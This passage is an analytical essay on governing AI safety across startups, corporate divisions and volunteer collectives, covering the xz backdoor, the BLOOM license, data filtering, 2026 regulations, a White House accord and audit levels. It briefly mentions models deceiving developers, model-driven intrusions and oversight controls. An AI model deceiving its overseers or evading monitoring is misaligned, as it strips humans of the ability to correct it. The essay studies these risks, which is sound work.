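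The maintainer's workload made the project vulnerable. Overworked maintainers usually need a second maintainer, but here the second maintainer was the attacker. Debian's identity checks might have deterred someone using a false name, but they apply only to Debian's own members, not to developers of the outside projects it distributes.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each module, so that no one has to trust a single maintainer. That would help, but a project with one tired volunteer may not find several reviewers. An automatic check that the packaged release matches the public source would take less labor, although Przymus and Durieux note that the two often differ for innocent reasons.

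Help came after the attack became public. In the last months before the discovery, 19 developers were active in the project, and afterwards 322 people interacted with it. A longtime contributor became the second maintainer. An AI collective could look for its weak points earlier by asking which safety tasks would stop if a particular person took a month off.

### What contributors think they control

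The maintainer of xz and the engineers at LAION wanted to fix the faults in their work. Contributors may feel less responsible when the software works as intended and somebody uses it to hurt people. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder et al., 2022) is based on interviews with contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos that can put one person's face on another's body.

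The contributors believed strongly in the freedom to use software for any purpose, which the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". They also tended to regard technology as neutral and deepfakes as inevitable. These beliefs shaped what they thought they could do. There seems to be little point in trying to prevent abuse if anyone may use the software for anything and someone else would build it anyway.

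Widder and colleagues placed harms on a continuum, from those caused by how a system is built to those caused by how people use it. Openness works well against the first kind because anyone can inspect the code and fix mistakes. It does much less against harmful use, since a person who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate doesn't need to tell the project, and reading the code won't reveal it.

The contributors were right that they couldn't control what strangers did with a copy, but they did control which features they built, how easy the software was to use and whose questions they answered. Even if someone else would eventually have built a similar tool, a two-year delay might have spared some victims. The study covered one project, whose members may be unusual, since people who think deepfakes are too dangerous are unlikely to have joined.

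### BigScience's charter and license

BigScience tried to set written limits on how its model could be used. It divided its work among about thirty working groups, each with chairs, on subjects such as data, training, evaluation and ethics. Contributors could join more than one group and largely chose their own tasks. The project therefore had the specialized roles of a mechanistic organization, but most of the people in them were volunteers.

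The project also wrote an ethical charter and a license for BLOOM. The charter set out contributors' shared values, such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility, but had no legal force. The license was meant to bind users. It prohibited uses such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone would commit a crime, and required anyone who passed on the model to pass on the restrictions. *Stronger Together* (2023) treats charters, licenses and technical documentation as complementary tools. For example, a hospital can learn from the documentation what the model does badly, while the license forbids it from relying on the model for a diagnosis.

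The license conflicts with Freedom 0, so many open-source developers would not call BLOOM open source. The license is also hard to enforce. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably read it, but a criminal can ignore it, and BigScience, as a temporary project, has no permanent staff to look for violations. BigScience formalized its limits but gained no practical way to stop someone who had already downloaded the weights.

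A collective can try to put a safeguard into the model itself. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed material related to biological threats from models' training data. The resulting models contained much less knowledge of the subject and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Unlike a license, this safeguard doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, but developers have to filter the data before training starts.

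### Collectives and hosting platforms in 2026

Companies have replaced collectives as the developers of the most capable downloadable models, because the computing costs far more than volunteers can raise. EleutherAI's Comma models, released in 2025, have 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion. The Comma models are notable mainly for showing what a developer can do by training on openly licensed and public-domain text, which anyone may inspect. Collectives now matter to safety more through datasets, tools and research than through powerful models.

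Both collectives and companies distribute their work through hosting platforms such as Hugging Face. A platform can order its employees to remove a file, which gives it some of the authority that a collective lacks. In 2023 Hugging Face told 404 Media that it scanned uploads, moderated content and acted on users' reports, but that users were responsible for what they uploaded. The seven-month wait over the flagged LAION entry shows how this arrangement can delay action, because a platform and a collective can each leave a report to the other.

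Platforms have taken on more duties since then, mostly concerning sexual abuse. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, from the child safety nonprofit Thorn, lists removing models as a way for hosting sites to reduce the risk. In April 2024 the model-sharing site Civitai joined Amazon and other companies in adopting principles that Thorn had helped write. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not cover the models that produce such images.

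In practice, removing a model may still depend on its publisher. Runway ML took the old version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of code it no longer maintained. It came eight months after Thiel's report, and everyone who had downloaded the model in that time could keep using it.

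Linux distributors responded faster to the xz backdoor. Debian returned to an older version on the day Freund found it. Debian didn't need the xz project's agreement because distributors decide what goes into their own systems. Many users also receive updates from their distributor automatically. A hosting platform can give someone similar authority to suspend a model the same day, but it can't automatically replace copies people have already downloaded, because those copies usually don't check for updates.

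## Can one safety governance template fit every developer?

A single safety governance *template*, meaning one set of roles, procedures and checks for every developer, is likely to include requirements that some developers cannot meet. For example, if a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a faulty model within a day, OpenAI could comply, but a collective that had already published its weights could not, however careful its members were.

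Written templates already exist, such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical frontier developer. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and partly on California's SB 53 and elements shared by developers' own policies. It has sections on outside assessors, on who is responsible for which risks, and on promoting a healthy risk culture.

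### The argument for one template

The argument has four premises, and the simplest is that equally capable models are equally hazardous. A model that can teach someone to make a nerve agent poses the same danger whether volunteers or a large company trained it. But the hazard also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and close accounts, which a collective that publishes its weights can't do, so the premise may justify stricter rules for the collective. The premise also concerns how much risk is acceptable, and two developers could stay below the same limit with very different organizational structures.

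The case for a common minimum standard is that developers are tempted to cut safety work when their rivals do. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its general promise to pause. If every developer has to meet the same standard, being careful is less of a disadvantage. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the European code gives frontier developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. Experts also seem to think a shared list of measures is practical. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and at least 91 percent thought each one technically feasible. However, a technically feasible measure can still cost more than a small company can afford.

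Uniform rules would make developers easier to compare. A standard format would help evaluators such as Stelling and colleagues find each company's policies, though it would help less with comparing what developers do. That comparison requires developers to answer the same questions and run some of the same tests, but they can have different departments.

The remaining premise, that regulators shouldn't reward weak structure, is hard to dispute. If they asked less of loosely organized developers, a company could save money by staying disorganized or by moving its riskiest work into a small affiliate. A developer therefore shouldn't get an exemption because it lacks a safety department, though it may not need one if it has another way to do the same work.

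### Misfit, paperwork and cost

Contingency theory predicts that a uniform structure will suit some developers badly. Suppose a template requires two senior managers to approve any change to the safeguards on a running model. This rule might stop a careless change at Google, but at a startup with only two senior managers, it could leave a known fault unfixed overnight if one of them is on a long flight.

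A template also makes it easier to comply on paper. A developer could copy METR's draft, change a few details and publish it without changing how anyone at the company works. A regulator might then receive nearly identical documents from two companies with very different habits.

Making every developer use the same tests also means they will all miss the same faults. None of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update tracked sycophancy. If a regulator had required those tests and other developers had relied on them, they might all have missed the problem. When developers choose some of their own tests, one of them might find what the others overlooked.

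The cost would be hardest on small groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that even the lightest audit it proposes would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. If an employee costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 7 to 13 percent of annual payroll at a 15-person startup, but less than 0.1 percent at a company of 3,000. A volunteer collective may have no payroll. An expensive template could therefore protect large companies from competition as well as protect the public.

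But this objection is weaker for the most dangerous models. A group that can pay for a frontier training run can almost certainly pay for an audit, even if it has only twenty employees. The cost of an audit is mainly a reason to exempt developers whose models are much less capable.

### Three models of safety

Charles Vincent, a British psychologist, and René Amalberti, a French physician, objected to a single approach because industries achieve safety in different ways. *Approaches to Safety* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016), a book chapter about healthcare, described three models. The risks in this table are rough readings from their chart, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

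| Model | Approach to risk | Who holds power | Examples | Approximate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Embrace it | Individual experts | Deep-sea fishing, armed forces in wartime, trauma care | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| High reliability | Manage it | The team | Firefighting, merchant shipping, scheduled surgery | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ultra-safe | Avoid it | Regulators and supervisors | Civil aviation, nuclear power, blood transfusion | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |

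A similar chart in Amalberti's slides *Approaches to Safety* (2022) labels the scale "fatal risk". The scale is good only for orders of magnitude, because a flight, an operation and a fishing season are different kinds of exposure.

Fishing skippers go into dangerous waters because the most profitable fish are there. They have few procedures, a lot of autonomy and many accidents, but they aren't indifferent to safety. They told researchers they wanted better anti-collision systems, partly so they could keep trawling in poor visibility. Firefighters also face danger every day, but they rehearse as a team, and nobody is supposed to improvise without telling the others. Airlines try to keep their crews away from danger. When a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, the authorities grounded aircraft across Europe instead of relying on pilots to fly around the ash.

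Vincent and Amalberti thought an organization could become about ten times safer without changing safety models. In deep-sea fishing, for example, fatal accident rates differ by a factor of nine worldwide. A larger improvement usually requires moving to another model, which industries seldom do on their own. Parts of the chemical industry moved from the ultra-adaptive model to high reliability only after the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy and the European directive that followed in 1982. Companies that make this move lose some flexibility.

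The ultra-adaptive, high reliability and ultra-safe models roughly match creating, absorbing and reducing uncertainty in Grote's framework. Vincent and Amalberti add a claim about who should hold power and a warning about how many accidents to expect.

They also pointed out that a single hospital uses all three. Its pharmacy, radiotherapy and blood transfusion services are highly standardized. Much of the care on its wards combines fixed protocols, such as hand washing, with staff judgment. Its emergency surgeons have to adapt from hour to hour. The same surgical team might work in the high reliability way on a well-staffed Tuesday morning and improvise on a Sunday night, when the laboratory is closed and senior staff are at home.

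Even the most adaptive departments rely on a core of procedures that everyone follows. Vincent and Amalberti complained that hospitals have far more guidelines than staff can read, let alone follow, and thought it critical to identify the few that matter.

Leveson, who wants designers to build safety into the whole system, would disagree with part of this. She describes high reliability theory as part of the approach opposite to her own, which is systems engineering. In her view, an industry that depends on its workers' skill may be one where engineers haven't removed the hazards yet. Vincent and Amalberti partly agree. They say hospitals could control much of their work better, for example by giving scheduled and emergency operations to separate teams so that emergencies don't disrupt everything else.

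### Which model AI work resembles

An AI developer resembles a hospital more than an airline because its tasks vary so much. Publishing a model's weights calls for the ultra-safe approach because it is a single, irreversible act that requires no improvisation. Removing known illegal images from a dataset, as LAION did, requires none either.

Cybersecurity evaluations are closer to high reliability work. The team deliberately handles something dangerous and knows some of what could go wrong, so its members need to monitor the run and adapt together. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers instead treated these evaluations as ultra-safe work, trusting the containment without the inspections that justify such trust in a nuclear plant.

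Looking for faults that nobody has imagined is ultra-adaptive work, since it depends on skilled people following their hunches. But the comparison with fishing is flawed in an important way, because a fishing crew mostly risks its own lives and has chosen to, while an AI researcher's experiment can harm people who have never heard of the company. So a developer should let its testers work this way only inside an environment that contains the effects of their mistakes, and should run that environment in the ultra-safe way.

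Launching a new frontier model does not really fit any of the three. The ultra-safe approach works by limiting exposure to what Vincent and Amalberti call "a finite list of breakdowns", but a new model may fail in ways nobody has listed. A developer also could not show that it had reached ultra-safe levels, so if it says it works like an airline, it can be describing only its procedures. To show a risk below 1 in 100,000 from its record alone, it would need about 300,000 equally risky launches without a disaster.

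The same people may also struggle to switch between safety models. Fighter pilots follow ultra-safe rules in peacetime and adapt freely in war. According to Vincent and Amalberti, some keep breaking rules after they come home, while others are too cautious in their first days of combat. An AI tester who spends the morning inventing attacks and the afternoon running a compulsory checklist could have the same trouble. Giving the two jobs to different people may be better, as with scheduled and emergency surgery.

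All this counts against a single template, and also against separate templates for startups, corporate divisions and collectives. A startup and a corporate division that both store dangerous weights need similar security. People who guard weights need different rules from people who look for new faults, even if they work in the same building.

### What current rules make uniform

Governments have so far varied whom their rules cover more than what the rules ask for.

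| Rules | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models presumed to carry systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
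| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same thresholds as California, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | None among its four commitments | An outside auditor |

In Europe, the AI Act is binding but the code of practice is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may use other appropriate methods to show that they meet their duties under the act, and that the European Commission could start enforcing those duties in August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

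The safety chapter comes closest to regulating culture. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes it as a call for developers to assign clear responsibility for risks, give the people responsible enough resources, and foster a healthy risk culture, for example by regularly reminding employees of the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions internally. The code distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that it all works. Developers can decide which departments handle each responsibility.

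Under the code, anonymous surveys can also be one sign of a healthy culture if they show that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys measure safety climate, so they can't show whether anyone acts on those concerns.

The AI Act calls for smaller companies to have simpler ways to comply, and the code lets them ask the EU's AI Office for help with some of the work, such as outside evaluation. This reduces their burden without removing their safety duties.

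The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the act can exempt models under a free and open-source license from its transparency requirements but not its copyright requirements, and that models with systemic risk lose the exemption. Most collectives fall outside the safety chapter because their models are too small. BigScience, for example, trained BLOOM's 176 billion parameters on about 366 billion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about one twenty-sixth of the European threshold. LAION would have fallen outside the chapter for another reason, because it published a dataset and not a model.

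California's revenue threshold is harder to justify. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at more than $30 billion when it had no product. If such a laboratory trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to report critical incidents and publish a basic report about any model it released. But it would not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford, but the laboratory could also pay for safety work with investors' money, and its model would be just as dangerous as one from a company with higher revenue.

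Rules with the same name can also cover different events. Under California's law, a critical safety incident mostly means one that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or one in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that may not count. Brundage and colleagues found similar differences in the hazards that rules cover. The European code fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and information security. Of these three, the California and New York laws fully cover only information security. They also leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the European code partly covers.

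### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 says more about structure than the European code or the state laws do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
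- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the three lines of defense, with an outside auditor added. It suits the companies that signed (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX), which all have boards and a great deal of money. A volunteer collective would have to create a board before it could adopt the accord as written.

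The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". In October the administration's AI task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On December 3, the companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker, as the White House says the companies "will aim to" have an independent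 board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post).

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could usefully help find gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to judge it later. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model.

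### Auditing culture as well as documents

A developer can hire an auditor without being examined closely. Miles Brundage and more than forty contributors from universities, testing organizations and elsewhere proposed four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors see and how far they rely on the company's word. Brundage also criticized OpenAI's approach to releases in 2025.

| Level | Duration | What auditors examine about the organization | Estimated cost |
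|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Documents the company supplies, its organization chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Release checklists, records of decisions and escalated concerns, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Major decisions as they happen, internal messages about safety, safety culture across departments | Several million dollars a year |
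| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the third very difficult at the time and the fourth not yet feasible.

From the second level up, auditors would check culture by comparing what the policy says with what people do. Suppose a checklist shows that the biology tests finished on Tuesday, but a junior tester recalls in an interview that the company approved the launch on Monday. The checklist and policy alone would not reveal this problem. The auditor could then ask who approved the launch, whether anyone objected, and what happened to those who did. Brundage and colleagues thought interviews might also reveal that one part of a company habitually cuts corners, so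 auditors would know where to test the technical safeguards more closely.

They wanted auditors to judge the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. An auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company runs a more dangerous model internally with fewer safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face six months later mainly involved such a model.

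They expected culture to change slowly and suggested reviewing it once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as releases and incidents. An annual review might be too infrequent for a company growing as fast as OpenAI did. An extra review after a reorganization could also be reasonable.

Interviews also depend on employees speaking frankly, and the October dismissals may have made OpenAI's employees less willing to do so. Auditors can protect interviewees by talking to many of them and reporting only what several say, but this is hardly possible in a company of fifteen, where everyone will recognize who said what.

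Another weak point is that companies could still pay their own auditors at the lower levels, the ones available now. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and would require someone other than the audited company to pay from the third level up. Several contributors also work for organizations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing. The proposal has sensible safeguards, but nobody has yet shown that companies with such audits have fewer serious incidents.

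### Requiring functions instead of structures

A middle position would require every developer of hazardous models to perform the same functions, but let each decide how. The functions usually proposed are naming a person who decides on releases, giving someone the power to halt work, providing a way to report incidents, and having outsiders run checks. This position is compatible with contingency theory because of what organization theorists call *equifinality*, the idea that different structures can achieve the same result. It also resembles Vincent and Amalberti's view that even the most adaptive departments depend on a core of procedures.

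Two of the functions have some expert support. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent of the experts in the 2024 survey agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent agreed that outside audits before deployment would be. The survey collected opinions and did not measure whether these practices have worked.

Three hypothetical developers illustrate how this might work. A 15-person startup adapts a downloaded model to answer patients' questions for clinics. A large company's AI division trains frontier models. A volunteer collective is about to publish the weights of a new model.

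| Function | Startup | Division | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | A founder | One executive, with the parent company's approvals recorded | An elected release manager |
| Power to halt | Any employee can switch the service off | Testers can block a launch, and only the board can overrule them | Any of several members can veto the release; the owner of the computers can stop training |
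| Incident reporting | One person reads complaints and tells the clinics and the model's original developer | An on-call team receives reports from every department | Members take turns reading a public inbox |
| Outside checks | Tests shared with similar startups | A full audit, including internal models | Public inspection, plus specialists for illegal or dangerous material |

The startup can do most of this cheaply. If twenty startups use the same downloaded model, they could split a $400,000 assessment of it, paying $20,000 each, and then each test only its own changes. The startup's problem is independence, because the founder who decides on releases also needs the next sale, and nobody at the company is senior enough to overrule the founder. Anyone may switch the service off, but the founder can switch it back on a minute later. The startup could require an outside director or one of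 the clinics to approve a restart, which would help if the outsider understood the fault and was willing to refuse the founder.

The division has plenty of people for every function, which makes it easier to lose track of who is responsible, as may have happened with Meta's chatbot guidelines. Naming one decision-maker would help only if that person had the final say. If an executive at the parent company can reverse a halt by phone, the division has named the wrong person. The division could instead be required to record every reversal, with reasons, and show the records to its auditor.

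The functions fit the collective worst. It can name a release manager, but a name on a mailing list may not belong to a real person, as happened with Jia Tan in the xz project. It can ask volunteers to check an inbox, but it can do little if they forget. A veto works only until the weights are public, after which nobody can halt anything. The collective's openness may make it better than the other two at outside checks.

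The list of functions is also incomplete, because none of the internal ones would have helped with the intrusions that Anthropic failed to notice. Developers need to detect trouble too, which the White House accord covers in its first layer. But the list could then grow to include security, training, record keeping and emergency planning, until it is as long as the template it was supposed to replace. A sensible limit would be to add a function only if the others fail without it. Detection meets that condition, but many reporting requirements probably don't.

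Letting developers choose their own structure also brings back the problem of paper compliance, since any developer can claim that it performs a function in its own way. Regulators could address this by testing performance. For example, an inspector could call at three on a Sunday morning, ask the developer to stop a running model, and measure only how long that takes. The startup might pass because an employee has the password on her phone, while the division might need an on-call engineer and an automatic cutoff. OpenAI would presumably have failed such a test, given its slow response to the alarm that Robinson described.

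No drill of this kind can help a collective after it has published a model's weights, so it would have to perform the function before then. It could first offer the model for a few months on a hosting company's servers, where outsiders could look for faults and the host could suspend the model. Many open-source developers would dislike giving a company that power, and the delay would not stop people from misusing the model once the weights were out. It would probably not be worth the trouble for a model as far below the legal thresholds as BLOOM, but if a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the delay would give the collective a chance to decide against publishing the weights.
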